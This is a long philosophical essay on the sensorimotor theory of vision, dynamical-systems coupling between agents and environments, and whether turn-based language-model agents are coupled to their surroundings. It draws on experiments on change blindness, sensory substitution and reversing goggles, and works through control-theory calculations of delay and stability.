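In one related experiment, eight experienced commercial pilots landed a flight simulator in poor visibility, using instruments projected onto the windscreen. On two of the approaches, a large jet stood on the runway ahead. Two of the eight didn't see it either time and landed through it. In another, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search one unchanging display for a series of different targets, up to 350 times in a row. Their search never became more efficient, and people who had memorized the display and searched it from memory were faster.

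The change blindness results count against a complete inner picture, but not against inner representation in general. Justin Broackes compares change blindness to the puzzles on cereal packets, in which people see two nearly identical drawings but miss a difference because they fail to compare them. O'Regan and Noë reply that the visual system does store information from one glance to the next, but that this information is not what a person sees. Their reply makes their position more plausible but the experiments less decisive, since someone who believes in sketchy inner representations can accept the same results.

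Movement also seems to matter for learning to see. In an experiment by Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan, people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, which vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards often failed to recognize the symbols half a degree from where they had learned them.

### Seeing through the skin

If sensorimotor contingencies make vision what it is, other senses should be able to substitute for it, provided their input changes with movement as visual input does. Starting in the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita developed devices that turn a television camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. One array, worn on the back, had 400 vibrators, far fewer than an eye has receptors.

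In the earliest trials the camera stood still, and blind users generally failed to identify the objects in front of it. Once they could move the camera themselves, they succeeded, and then began to perceive the objects as in front of them and not on their skin. Someone who had learned with the vibrators on the back could switch to the forehead without difficulty. Once, the zoom control moved and the pattern suddenly grew. The startled user threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrators were behind him.

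O'Regan and Noë take the effect of moving the camera to confirm the core of their theory. But a moving camera also delivers more information than a still one, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of controlling the camera from the benefit of the extra views. Whether the users saw is disputed. Bach-y-Rita put the word in quotation marks, partly because pictures of loved ones stirred no emotion in trained users. O'Regan and Noë think seeing comes in degrees, and that the device provides some parts of it, such as the laws of position and size, but not colour or depth from two eyes. They attribute the missing emotion to the users having formed their attachments through other senses.

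Charles Lenay and colleagues reduced the idea to a single light sensor on a finger, which beeps or vibrates whenever it points at a light. The signal is only on or off, so by itself it says nothing about distance. But a person who swings the arm while keeping the finger on the light has to turn the shoulder and elbow in a fixed relation. Suppose the light is straight ahead of the shoulder at a distance $L$, measured in lengths of the upper arm. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the upper arm and the torso and $\theta$ the angle inside the elbow, the geometry reduces to

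$$L = \frac{\sin\theta}{\cos(\theta - \alpha)}.$$

When a person keeps the sensor aimed at a light one upper-arm length away, the elbow opens by half a degree for every degree the shoulder turns. For a very distant light, it opens by a full degree. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, this relation is a coordination because it appears only while the person keeps aiming at the light. Users soon stop noticing the sensor's beeps and report an object in front of them, even when the sensor is silent.

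### Living with altered contingencies

Goggles that turn the visual world upside down, or swap left and right, change the laws relating movement to visual input. People who wear them for days or weeks are helpless at first. They can move around after a few days, and after about two weeks they report that the world feels normal.

People adapt to reversing goggles unevenly. After 18 days in them, a subject of the Austrian psychologist Ivo Kohler correctly saw cars driving on the right, but their number plates still looked like mirror writing. James Taylor found that adaptation was specific to the activities a wearer had practised, such as standing on one foot or riding a bicycle. His subject, who wore the goggles for only part of each day, could soon put them on or take them off without having to readapt. O'Regan and Noë argue that a single inner picture would have to turn over all at once,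 while separate skills can adapt one by one.

The patchiness also fits the four kinds of contingency. Goggles change the wearer's sensorimotor environment all at once, but the wearer has to rebuild each coordination separately. These studies had very few subjects and relied heavily on what the wearers said they saw. They are strong evidence that people relearn skilled movement, but weaker evidence about how the world looked to them in the meantime.

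### Paralysis and dreams

Several critics objected that paralysed people can see and that people have vivid visual experiences while asleep with their eyes shut. O'Regan and Noë reply that their theory requires knowledge of what would happen if one moved, not actual movement. A paralysed person can have that knowledge if they once had some control over what their eyes took in. O'Regan and Noë give the same answer for very brief flashes, which people see before their eyes have time to move.

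O'Regan and Noë make a larger concession about dreams, accepting that brain activity is enough to produce the experience. O'Regan and colleagues add that the brain needn't recreate a whole scene in detail, because the dreamer only has to suppose, wrongly, that more detail would appear if the eyes moved. Dreams should then be less stable than waking sight, since there is no outside world to consult. The dream researcher Stephen LaBerge told O'Regan and Noë that writing on a sign changes every time a dreamer looks at it, but they admit they can't show that dreams are less stable in general.

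The appeal to possible movement protects the theory from simple counterexamples, but it also changes the theory's claim. If a motionless person's brain can hold knowledge of possible movements, and that knowledge can produce an experience there, the theory looks more like an account of which brain states matter than an alternative to explaining experience by brain states. Its defenders can answer that this knowledge is still about the body and the world. The provision about earlier control is also a substantive claim, and it connects the theory to research on whether animals need self-produced movement to learn to see.

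### Causes and constituents

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the theory rests on a confusion between what causes an experience and what the experience consists in. Striking a match causes a flame but is not part of it. In his view, sensory input causes an experience, and the experience causes behaviour. Movement and skill could then greatly influence what people see without being part of seeing.

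O'Regan and Noë argue that an experience is something a person does. The skilled activity is the experience, rather than a cause of it. They compare consciousness with life. A human being needs a beating heart to live, but the heart does not generate some further thing called life. To be alive is to be able to do things like breathe, grow and reproduce. Broackes objects that swimming in the rain is something a person does, while the experience of it is something the person gets from doing it. O'Regan and Noë reply that people do talk this way, but that they are mistaken to do so.

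Block also accuses them of behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than patterns of stimulus and response. In their best answer, they compare two people wearing reversing goggles, one who has adapted and one who has just put them on. The wearers' movements have the same effects on their senses, but their experiences differ because only the first has mastered the new contingencies. The theory therefore involves more than stimulus and response. This doesn't settle the dispute about causes, because Block could describe this mastery as a brain state that causes the difference in experience.

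### Can anyone test the theory?

O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that no single experiment could refute their theory. They present it as a general framework, like Faraday's field of force, which redefined what physicists meant by force. They defend it by saying that it connects results from separate lines of research and suggests new experiments, including the work on change blindness. But each of those results also has its own explanation that doesn't need the framework.

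The sensorimotor theory makes some specific predictions. Suppose a computer tracks a person's eyes and makes a patch red whenever the person looks straight at it and green whenever the person looks away. After enough training, the person should come to see green in the corner of the eye and red at the centre as the same colour. Nobody had done exactly this by 2001, but Kohler had come close with goggles tinted blue on one side and yellow on the other, whose wearers eventually reported seeing colours normally. Critics attacked Kohler's experiments, but O'Regan and colleagues cite later work with half-tinted glasses that did find adaptation. If such an experiment failed, a defender could give up the claim about colour and keep the framework.

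### What an artificial system would need

To have sensorimotor contingencies, a system needs outputs that can vary and inputs that change with them in a regular way. Buhrmann and colleagues define the sensorimotor environment by how inputs change when outputs vary freely, and varying a system's outputs in this way can test whether it has contingencies. They cite an experiment in which researchers drove a four-legged robot's legs from outside and measured how its sensors responded. The relations between motors and sensors depended on the floor and on the robot's build. A program that analyses recorded video fails the test, because its output doesn't affect the next frame. A camera on a motorized mount passes, and so does the faulty missile, so a system can have contingencies without any skill.

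Mastery also requires that the system's outputs depend on its inputs in reliable patterns that exploit the contingencies for some task, and that there is a standard by which it does this well or badly. One sign of mastery is that the system can find out by acting what no single input would reveal, as the simulated agent does with the width of a bump. Another is that its performance suffers when the contingencies change, as people's does when they get new glasses. Being able to state the contingencies is neither necessary nor sufficient for mastery. A program that can explain why a tilted plate looks oval has shown that it knows this contingency, but has not yet shown practical knowledge of it.

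The two accounts differ on whether a system must have acquired its skill. O'Regan and Noë credit the missile with mastery, although engineers built that mastery in. Buhrmann and colleagues describe mastery as growing while an agent develops. To apply their account, one would have to decide whether training that ended before the system was deployed counts as part of its development.

It's also unclear whether the system needs a body. Block imagined programming the few contingencies of a paralysed and nearly blind person into a laptop, and concluded that on the sensorimotor theory the laptop would see. O'Regan and Noë replied that the laptop wouldn't have the relevant knowledge, which is familiarity with the effects of bodily movement. In the same reply, they accept that shifting attention is a kind of action too, even when no muscle moves. If so, a system might explore without limbs, though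 they still hold that the sensory feel of perception depends on the body.

Conscious experience would require still more. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the example of a table-tennis robot that learns its own contingencies and uses them to win, and thought it implausible that such a machine has any visual experience. O'Regan and Noë agree, because they consider that robot too simple. But they hold that a robot would have at least primitive visual experiences if it had a body, mastered its contingencies and could use that mastery to deal with the world thoughtfully and adaptably.

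## Agent and environment as coupled dynamical systems

Buhrmann and colleagues described their simulated agent with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. The theory also defines coupling exactly.

### State, rate of change and parameter

The state of a system is what one needs to know about it now, besides the laws it obeys, to predict what it will do next. For a heated room, the state is the temperature. The rate of change is how fast the state is rising or falling at a given moment. A parameter is a quantity that affects how the state changes but is not affected by the state, such as the temperature outdoors.

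Suppose a heater warms the room from the earlier example by $H$ degrees every ten minutes. The room still loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature $T$ and the 10 °C outdoors, so for each ten minutes,

$$\text{change in } T = H - 0.1\,(T - 10).$$

The proportional controller described earlier worked out its heating afresh from the current gap, so it had no state of its own. A different heater might keep its last setting and adjust it a little each time, turning itself up when the room is below 20 °C and down when it is above:

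$$\text{change in } H = 0.05\,(20 - T).$$

This heater has a state, $H$, which is a parameter in the room's equation, and the room's state, $T$, is a parameter in the heater's.

If the room starts at 14 °C with just enough heating to keep it there ($H = 0.4$), it warms to 24.2 °C after 14 steps, cools to 17.1 °C after 28, and then oscillates around 20 °C with smaller and smaller swings. Neither the room nor the heater would oscillate alone. With fixed heating, the room drifts smoothly towards a single temperature. If the room were held at 14 °C, the heating would increase by the same amount at every step.

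### Two equations for an agent in its world

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, gave this arrangement a general form. He models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are, in general, jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. Leaving out any further influences from outside the pair, his equations are

$$\dot{x}_A = A\big(x_A;\, S(x_E)\big), \qquad \dot{x}_E = E\big(x_E;\, M(x_A)\big).$$

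Here $x_A$ is the agent's state, which can be a long list of numbers, such as the activity of every neuron, and $x_E$ is the environment's state. A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The functions $A$ and $E$ determine how the two states change. The sensory function $S$ converts the environment's state into parameters of the agent, and the motor function $M$ converts the agent's state into parameters of the environment.

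Without $M$, the agent would receive input from the environment but have no effect on it. Weather affects a room in this way, since a cold night cools the room but the room does not change the weather. Similarly, a person watching a film cannot change the next scene. To check for coupling, one could change the agent's state and see whether the environment then develops differently, and then change the environment's state and see whether the agent does.

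Many systems, such as two planets that pull on each other, are coupled in this sense without being an agent and its environment. For an agent to suit its environment, Beer also requires the coupled system's path over time to satisfy a given constraint. For an animal, the constraint might be that it stays alive. The equations do not determine which constraint matters, so they do not settle whether a system meets the fourth condition, self-regulation.

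### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the steam-engine governor the standard example of coupling in cognitive science. An engine that drives factory machinery has to run at a constant speed even though its workload and boiler pressure vary. In the governor usually credited to James Watt, the engine's flywheel turns a spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the throttle valve, which lets less steam into the pistons. When the engine slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens.

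Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes van Gelder's comparison between the Watt governor and an imaginary computational governor. The computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and the valve adjustment needed to produce it, adjust the valve, and start again. Separate components would do these jobs and pass each other representations, internal states that stand for the speed or the pressure, while another component kept the steps in order. A coding agent's turn is organized in a similar way.

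The Watt governor has no such stages, since the arms rise while the valve closes and the engine slows. Van Gelder described the arms with the equation

$$\ddot{\theta} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\dot{\theta}.$$

The angle between the arms and the vertical is $\theta$, and $\ddot{\theta}$ is its acceleration. The first term is the outward push from the spinning, where $\omega$ is the engine's speed and $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is gravity pulling down the arms, which have length $l$, and the third is friction in the hinges. Engine speed is a parameter in the equation for the arms but a state in the equation for the engine, where the valve setting, which depends on $\theta$, is a parameter. The governor and the engine are therefore coupled in Beer's sense.

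It is tempting to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder had two replies. If the angle represents the speed because the speed causes it, there is the difficulty that the angle also controls the speed, through the valve. And the two only correspond when the system is steady. Setting the arms' movement to zero in the equation gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}.$$

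The 30 cm arms of a centrifugal governor settle at 34° from vertical if the spindle turns once a second, and at 55° if it turns 1.2 times a second. When the speed jumps from one to the other, the arms are still at 34° for a moment, so their angle doesn't match the speed just when the governor is needed most. Van Gelder concluded that representation is too simple a concept to describe the relation between arm angle and speed, and that coupling describes it better.

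Neither lag nor mutual influence rules out representation. A thermometer placed in a hot bath takes time to respond, but it still measures the temperature. A thermostat's reading is both an effect and a cause of the room's temperature, and it is still a reading. The philosopher William Bechtel argued that the arm angle of the Watt governor does represent the engine's speed. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) calls the rejection of representation too hasty because it rests on intuitions about very simple systems. The paper recommends considering the MONIAC instead, a computer that modelled a national economy with flowing water. The water levels in such a machine continuously influence one another, and they also stand for quantities such as income and savings.

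Van Gelder's example does establish the narrower claim that a device can regulate well without separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting. Wheeler accepts that a computational governor could do the job too, but says that Watt's isn't one. He adds that anyone who disagrees must explain what the representations in the Watt governor are and what they do.

### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

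Most people wouldn't call what the governor does cognitive. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent whose task comes a little closer. Objects fall towards the agent, which can only move left and right. It should catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye has seven rays, each giving a stronger signal the nearer an object is along it.

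Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to each other and drive two motor neurons. Each neuron changes continuously according to an equation of the form

$$\tau_i\,\dot{s}_i = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j + b_j) + I_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the neuron's state, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $b_j$ sets how easily neuron $j$ becomes active, $I_i$ is input from the eye, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how sluggishly the neuron responds. With the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent, the whole system has 16 equations.

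An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths and the other constants. It scored agents only on their horizontal distance from the object at the end of each fall, so it did not favour any particular way of telling the shapes apart. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials. It centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. The scans narrow until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but if it is a diamond, the agent pauses after the second reversal and moves off.

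Beer found that the agent mainly responds to width. It avoids any object with a corner on its left or right side, but a corner pointing down has little effect. To find out when the agent decides, he swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The agent was committed to catching at some moments and uncommitted again at later ones. Its choice became stable only when the catch or the escape was nearly complete.

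To explain this, Beer held an object still at each point in the agent's view and calculated the sideways speed at which the agent would eventually settle. At some positions it would move towards the object, at others away from it, and in a central region it would stop. In an actual fall, the agent never quite reaches these speeds because the object moves on before the neurons have fully responded. This lag makes the agent overshoot, which produces the scanning. A circle ends up in the central region as the agent runs out of momentum. For a wider object, the regions where the agent moves away are larger, so it moves away from a diamond before the diamond can get trapped in the central region.

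Predictions based on this explanation held up. Beer expected the agent to catch diamonds in two further ranges of width, both wider than any it had met, and it did. When he cut a single connection between two interneurons as a circle entered the central region, the agent avoided the circle.

Beer concludes that the network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". Part of his evidence is that when he stopped objects in mid-air, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond at one distance but did the opposite closer in. The network sorts the shapes correctly only during a fall in which the object's motion and the agent's scanning change the input in the usual order. He also found no circle or corner detectors among the neurons.

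The object is in view for most of each trial, so the agent has little need for an internal representation of it. Beer partly accepts this criticism. His result shows that this kind of discrimination can belong to the agent and environment together, but tasks that require remembering something out of sight are a harder test.

### Understanding the pair from its parts

In the abstract of a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer describes the proper unit of analysis as the entire system of brain, body and environment, not just the brain. A more radical version of this view holds that one cannot understand a coupled pair from its parts at all.

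The heater and the room support only part of the radical version. Someone who watched them separately would see no swinging, so studying parts in isolation can miss what the pair does. But someone who has both equations, and knows that each state appears in the other's equation, can calculate every swing, so it doesn't follow that the pair has a nature beyond the parts and their connection.

Beer could describe the behaviour of the coupled system as a whole, but he could explain it only by separating the agent from the object and asking how each affected the other. He notes that this separation is mathematically rigorous only when the agent changes much faster than its input. In his agent the two timescales overlap, so to explain the details he had to account for the agent's lag in responding to its input. He therefore expects less from explanations by components than cognitive scientists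 often do, but he still uses them.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Some philosophers go further and argue that when a mind is coupled to something outside the head, that thing can become part of the mind. Critics call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, arguing that coupling alone doesn't make the thing part of the mind. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends as the air warms, and the bending affects the air through the heater, but the bending happens in the strip, not in the room. Block's objection to the sensorimotor theory of seeing is similar.

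In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth replied with a simulation of two agents coupled by sound. They report that the interaction as a whole had properties that do not reduce to the isolated agents' contributions, and that the activity of the coupled networks had formal properties that are impossible for those networks in isolation. They argue that the charge of fallacy underestimates the effects nonlinear interactions can have.

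A simple example illustrates the second claim. A single quantity that changes continuously under a fixed law, with only one possible rate of change at each value, cannot oscillate, because it would have to both rise and fall through the same value. Two such quantities can oscillate if coupled, and each is then a necessary part of the process that produces the oscillation.

Whether that process is a mind, or part of one, is a separate question. Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam can synchronize, which neither could do alone, but this is no reason to think the beam keeps time. An effect that isolated networks can't produce also may not depend on mutual influence. A network that received only a recording of its partner's output would do things it could not do without input, even though it could not influence its partner.

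Froese and colleagues' argument counts against the view that interaction only triggers processes that were already complete, but it doesn't supply a criterion for which interactions are cognitive. The third of the four conditions doesn't need one, since it concerns whether the agent and its surroundings are coupled. A coding agent could be coupled to a folder of files without the files being part of its mind.

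### What continuity and reciprocity leave out

Van Gelder emphasized two features of the governor, that it changes smoothly and that the influence runs both ways at once. A philosophical objection to much of the later discussion is that these features explain very little about cognition, since every thermostat with a proportional valve has them. Beer partly agrees in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, where he considers the mathematical idea of a dynamical system too weak by itself to serve as a scientific theory of anything.

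Work by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer supports the objection. They evolved simulated agents that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them shut for inedible food. One of two smells signalled which kind was coming, but the meaning of the smells switched without warning, so a successful agent had to learn from its mistakes. The simplest successful network had three neurons and changed continuously, as the governor does. The researchers attributed its success to several distinct regions of activity, which in effect recorded the current rule. The agent responded differently to the same smell depending on which region the network was in, and getting edible or inedible food moved the network from one region to another.

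Phattanasri and her colleagues could summarize this as a finite state machine, a diagram of a few discrete states with arrows between them. The summary loses detail, but it isn't arbitrary, since the regions were there in the continuous activity. So a system that changes smoothly at one level can still be usefully described in steps at another. This agent differed from the governor in how it carried its past forward. The governor always returns towards one steady speed, and nothing in it records whether the last disturbance came from the load or the boiler.

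Coupling is therefore much weaker evidence that a system meets the sensorimotor criterion than advocates of the governor example have suggested. A system can be coupled to its environment without mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, as the faulty missile is.

### Continuous time or mutual dependence

None of this decides whether a system that works in turns can be coupled in the first place. Beer's definition of a dynamical system, in the paper on circles and diamonds, is very liberal. Time may run continuously or in steps, and states may be numbers or symbols. Finite state machines count, as do Turing machines, the idealized computers of mathematical theory. On this definition, a coding agent and the computer it works on can form a coupled pair:

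$$x_A(t+1) = A\big(x_A(t);\, S(x_E(t))\big), \qquad x_E(t+1) = E\big(x_E(t);\, M(x_A(t))\big).$$

The agent's state $x_A$ is mostly the text in its context, since its weights stay fixed, and the environment's state $x_E$ is the state of the files and programs.

Wheeler's definition of coupling is more demanding. The state of each system must determine how the other is changing "at any particular moment", and he describes the two as evolving together through continuous mutual interaction. A language-model agent that waits for its model to finish generating does not meet this definition, because the model and the files do not affect each other during generation.

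Whether a pair of systems changes in steps or continuously can alter how it behaves. The heater and room overshoot to 24.2 °C if they change in ten-minute steps, but only to 22.9 °C if the same equations run in continuous time. The mutual dependence is the same in both versions. Turn-taking therefore raises the question of whether coupled systems must influence each other at every moment, or whether it is enough that, at some point in every cycle, the way each one changes depends on the other's state.

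## Whether a loop that proceeds in turns can be coupled

A critic of language-model agents can turn Wheeler's demand for mutual influence at every moment into an argument:

1. Two systems are coupled only if each influences the other at every moment.
2. While a language model generates, its input stays fixed, so nothing that happens in the environment influences it.
3. In a waiting environment nothing changes while the model generates, so the agent does not influence the environment during that time either.
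4. Therefore the agent and its environment exchange messages, but they are not coupled.

Rafiee and Sutton contrast an agent that waits for input and then processes it with one that moves deliberately to find out what is there, as people do when they shift their heads to make sense of an ambiguous scene. This contrast fits the enactivist objection to turn-taking. A person keeps seeing while moving their head, whereas a language model receives no new input until it has finished writing.

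The conclusion follows because coupling requires influence at every moment and the model's input is fixed while it generates. If the environment waits during generation, influence is missing in the other direction too. The argument is no weaker in a live environment, where the world changes during generation but the model still can't respond until its next turn.

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws a similar contrast in formal terms. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, and its usual set-up is turn-based. The environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until a new observation arrives. With $s$ for the environment's state and $a$ for the action,

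$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The paper proposes a real-time alternative in which both sides move in unison, each producing its next value from the current pair:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The state that the new action responds to has changed by the time the action is ready. But the real-time version also proceeds in steps, so proceeding in steps can't be what makes an interaction turn-based.

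### Steps, delay and blocking

The argument from turn-taking conflates three properties that can occur separately. Discreteness means the agent and its environment affect each other only at separate moments. Loop delay is the time from an observation to when the action based on it takes effect. Blocking means the agent takes in nothing new while it decides what to do.

Working in steps and having a delay are separate properties of a loop. A controller that reads a motor's speed a thousand times a second works in steps but has almost no delay. In a shower at the end of a long pipe, the water follows the tap smoothly but ten seconds late, and the person under it feels the temperature the whole time.

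An agent can also have a long delay without blocking. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) studies agents whose computations overlap. Suppose a large model needs one second to choose an action. Ten copies started a tenth of a second apart can supply ten actions a second. Each action is still based on an observation that is a second old, but a new observation enters every tenth of a second. The paper treats the duration of the environment's steps separately from the agent's decisions, which requires defining what the environment does when no action is ready. For example, a robot arm might hold its position, while a car would keep rolling.

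A coding agent with a blocking loop has all three properties, and developers can change them one at a time. A faster model shortens the delay, but the agent still proceeds in steps. If the scaffold started a second model call whenever a new message arrived, the agent would no longer be blocked, but each reply would take as long as before.

### Machines that act in steps

Most modern controllers are digital. One that regulates an engine samples its speed, calculates a correction to the valve, and holds the valve there until the next sample. Between samples the controller acts on the engine, but the engine doesn't act on the controller. If coupling required mutual influence at every moment, an engine would be coupled to a Watt governor but not to a digital controller that sampled its speed a thousand times a second, even if the two kept the speed equally steady.

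The simulated agents in the sensorimotor literature also proceed in steps. Beer's circle-catcher and Buhrmann and colleagues' bump-finder ran on digital computers, which advance the equations in short time steps. A defender of continuous coupling can fairly reply that the steps belong to the method of calculation and that the equations are continuous. But if we can learn about continuous coupling from a stepwise simulation, then steps that are short enough make no difference to the behaviour that coupling is supposed to explain.

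Other work close to this tradition uses steps by design. The agent in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) runs in decision cycles, which the paper contrasts with those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning cycle begins with an observation and ends with an action, much like the reflex arc Dewey criticized. The enactive agent begins each cycle by choosing an interaction to try to bring about, including the part the environment is to play in it.

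*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes agent and environment as two machines coupled in discrete time, and likens this to Beer's use of continuous time. The agent is a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state. The environment is a Mealy machine, whose output also depends on the input it has just received. A coding agent and its files fit this description. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025), about a program that draws with a person, measures the depth of each coupling by its number of turns. It also records how long the coupling lasted and who started and ended it.

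These works show that researchers who take sensorimotor ideas seriously use "coupling" for stepwise exchanges. They don't show that this usage is right, since a strict enactivist could say that these researchers borrowed the word without the requirement behind it.

### People who act in steps

People are a harder case for the strict view, because some of their control also seems to come in steps. In the 1940s, the psychologists Kenneth Craik and Margaret Vince studied people tracking a target that jumped without warning. When a second jump came soon after the first, people responded to it late. Craik concluded that a person works like a controller that samples its input, making two or three corrections a second and carrying out each one without feedback before planning the next. The movement looks smooth because people can usually predict what they will have to do, and because muscles and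 limbs blend one correction into the next.

Psychologists call the delay in responding to the second of two close signals the psychological refractory period. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it also occurs in sustained control, such as steering or balancing. Thirteen people each used a joystick to move a dot on a screen, following a target that jumped left or right, sometimes twice in quick succession. In one condition the joystick set the dot's position, in another its speed, and in others its acceleration. The second response was slower than the first when the jumps came close together, whereas a controller that worked continuously with a fixed delay would respond equally late to every jump. The slowing occurred at gaps of up to 250 milliseconds when the joystick set position, 350 when it set speed and 550 when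 it set acceleration.

These durations are upper estimates, and a different calculation from the same data gives about 150, 200 and 250 milliseconds. When the joystick set speed or acceleration, the effect appeared only if the second jump reversed the direction of the first. Van de Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that continuous control was still the dominant model, and that other researchers had evidence for it in how people keep their balance. Intermittent control is therefore a serious hypothesis about people, but the dispute was unsettled at the time of the study.

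Acting in steps may even have advantages. In an earlier experiment by Loram and colleagues, people controlled an unstable virtual object with gentle taps on a joystick, at about two taps a second. They coped better with unexpected changes in the system than when they kept hold of the stick. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest this is because acting and then waiting makes it easier to tell which change in the input came from the action, and so helps to solve the problem of reafference. They add that intermittent control suits any controller that has to do slow calculations, because it can plan the next action while quickly carrying out the previous plan.

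Vision samples in steps too. The eyes jump to a new point several times a second, and people see little during each jump.

The best reply to all this is that the body keeps moving and sensing between corrections. Reflexes that hold a joint at its angle respond within 40 to 100 milliseconds, while responses that involve a choice take more than 120. A person planning one correction is still standing, and their muscles are still resisting the load. Their senses also keep working during the refractory period. *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* finds the evidence highly consistent with a single serial channel somewhere between sensing and moving, which limits how many responses a person can plan at once. *Modularity in motor control*, an editorial, describes a proposal that sensory input arrives in parallel and converges on such a channel, with an interval of about half a second in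 whole-body control. Under this proposal, people keep taking in sensory input while planning is delayed, which a blocked language model does not do.

This reply weakens the argument, though, which now requires only that some part of the agent, not necessarily the part that makes choices, be in contact with the world at every moment. Whether the agent is coupled then depends on what else is running while the model generates. A scaffold that stops any command after two minutes has one small reflex of this kind, and a more elaborate scaffold could have many.

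### How long a step may last

A simple calculation shows when steps do harm. Suppose an agent has to bring a cursor onto a fixed mark. Every $T$ seconds it looks at the distance $x$ between them, and until its next look it moves the cursor towards the mark at a speed of $k$ times that distance. In one period the cursor covers $kT$ times the distance, so

$$x_{n+1} = (1 - kT)\,x_n.$$

The error shrinks only if $1 - kT$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $kT$ must lie between 0 and 2. The gain $k$ must therefore stay below 0.4 per second if the agent looks every 5 seconds, and below 20 per second if it looks every 0.1 seconds.

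With a gain of 0.5 and a look every 5 seconds, each error is $-1.5$ times the last. A cursor that starts 10 cm to the left of the mark ends up 15 cm to the right of it, then 22.5 cm to the left. With the same gain and a look every 0.1 seconds, the error is less than 1 cm after 5 seconds. But an agent that looks only every 5 seconds can still land on the mark in one move if its gain is 0.2, because $kT$ is then exactly 1.

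This agent has steps but no delay, because it starts to move the moment it looks. A language model starts to act only when it has finished generating. If that takes one full period, each movement rests on the sample before the latest one:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - kT\,x_{n-1}.$$

Now $kT$ has to stay below 1, so for the same steps, the delay halves the maximum gain. If the agent instead watches the cursor continuously, but its movements lag $L$ seconds behind what it sees, it is stable only if $kL$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

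| Loop | Stable if | Highest gain at 5 s (per second) | Highest gain at 0.1 s (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of length $T$, no delay | $kT < 2$ | 0.4 | 20 |
| Steps of length $T$, delay of one step | $kT < 1$ | 0.2 | 10 |
| No steps, delay of $L$ | $kL < \pi/2$ | 0.31 | 15.7 |

An agent that watches and responds to the screen continuously, but with a five-second delay, has to be more cautious than one that looks only every five seconds and responds at once. Requiring influence at every moment therefore picks out the wrong property, because the continuous agent meets that requirement and is still the worse controller.

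*Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* discusses Powers's model of a person following a target with a mouse. The model's gain is 2.5 per second and its delay is 0.2 seconds, so their product is 0.5, well within the limit. A stepwise agent with that gain and no delay would have to look at least every 0.8 seconds. An agent that looked every 5 seconds would have to react less than a sixth as strongly. The paper also gives an intermittent version of the model, in which the error builds up to a threshold and then triggers a short, ready-made movement.

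A target that moves raises a further difficulty, which no choice of gain removes. If the target moves at speed $v$ and the agent aims at the place where it last saw it, it misses by

$$d = vL.$$

If a target moves at 2 cm per second, an agent with a delay of 5 seconds misses by 10 cm, and one with a delay of 0.1 seconds misses by 2 mm. If the task tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$, the agent hits a target moving at speed $v$ only when its delay $L$ is below $\varepsilon / v$. This ratio is one measure of the environment's pace, since it is how long an observation stays accurate enough to act on. A click can fail for the same reason if the screen has changed since the screenshot, and researchers have also put language models into live environments to see how delay affects their performance.

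Prediction relaxes the limit, because an agent that estimates the target's speed can aim ahead of it. The agent then misses only by the error in that estimate multiplied by the delay. Mastery of sensorimotor contingencies can therefore make up for a slow response if the world is regular enough.

Whether a loop is coupled therefore depends on its delay relative to the pace of its environment. Keeping the strict definition means denying that a controller with steps of a millionth of a second is coupled to anything. Someone who requires only that the steps be short enough has to say what they must be short compared with, and the only good answer refers to how fast the surroundings change. The strict definition might still matter for other reasons, for instance if experience requires unbroken contact, but that would need a separate argument.

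### Chess by post and table tennis

Chess by post is about as far from continuous interaction as a game can be. Yet if either player had made a different move in March, the other's game in April would have gone differently. This is the kind of mutual dependence in Beer's equations. The position does not change while a player decides, so $v$ is zero and no delay is too long. Faster post would not bring the players into closer contact with the game, and most people play worse with only seconds per move.

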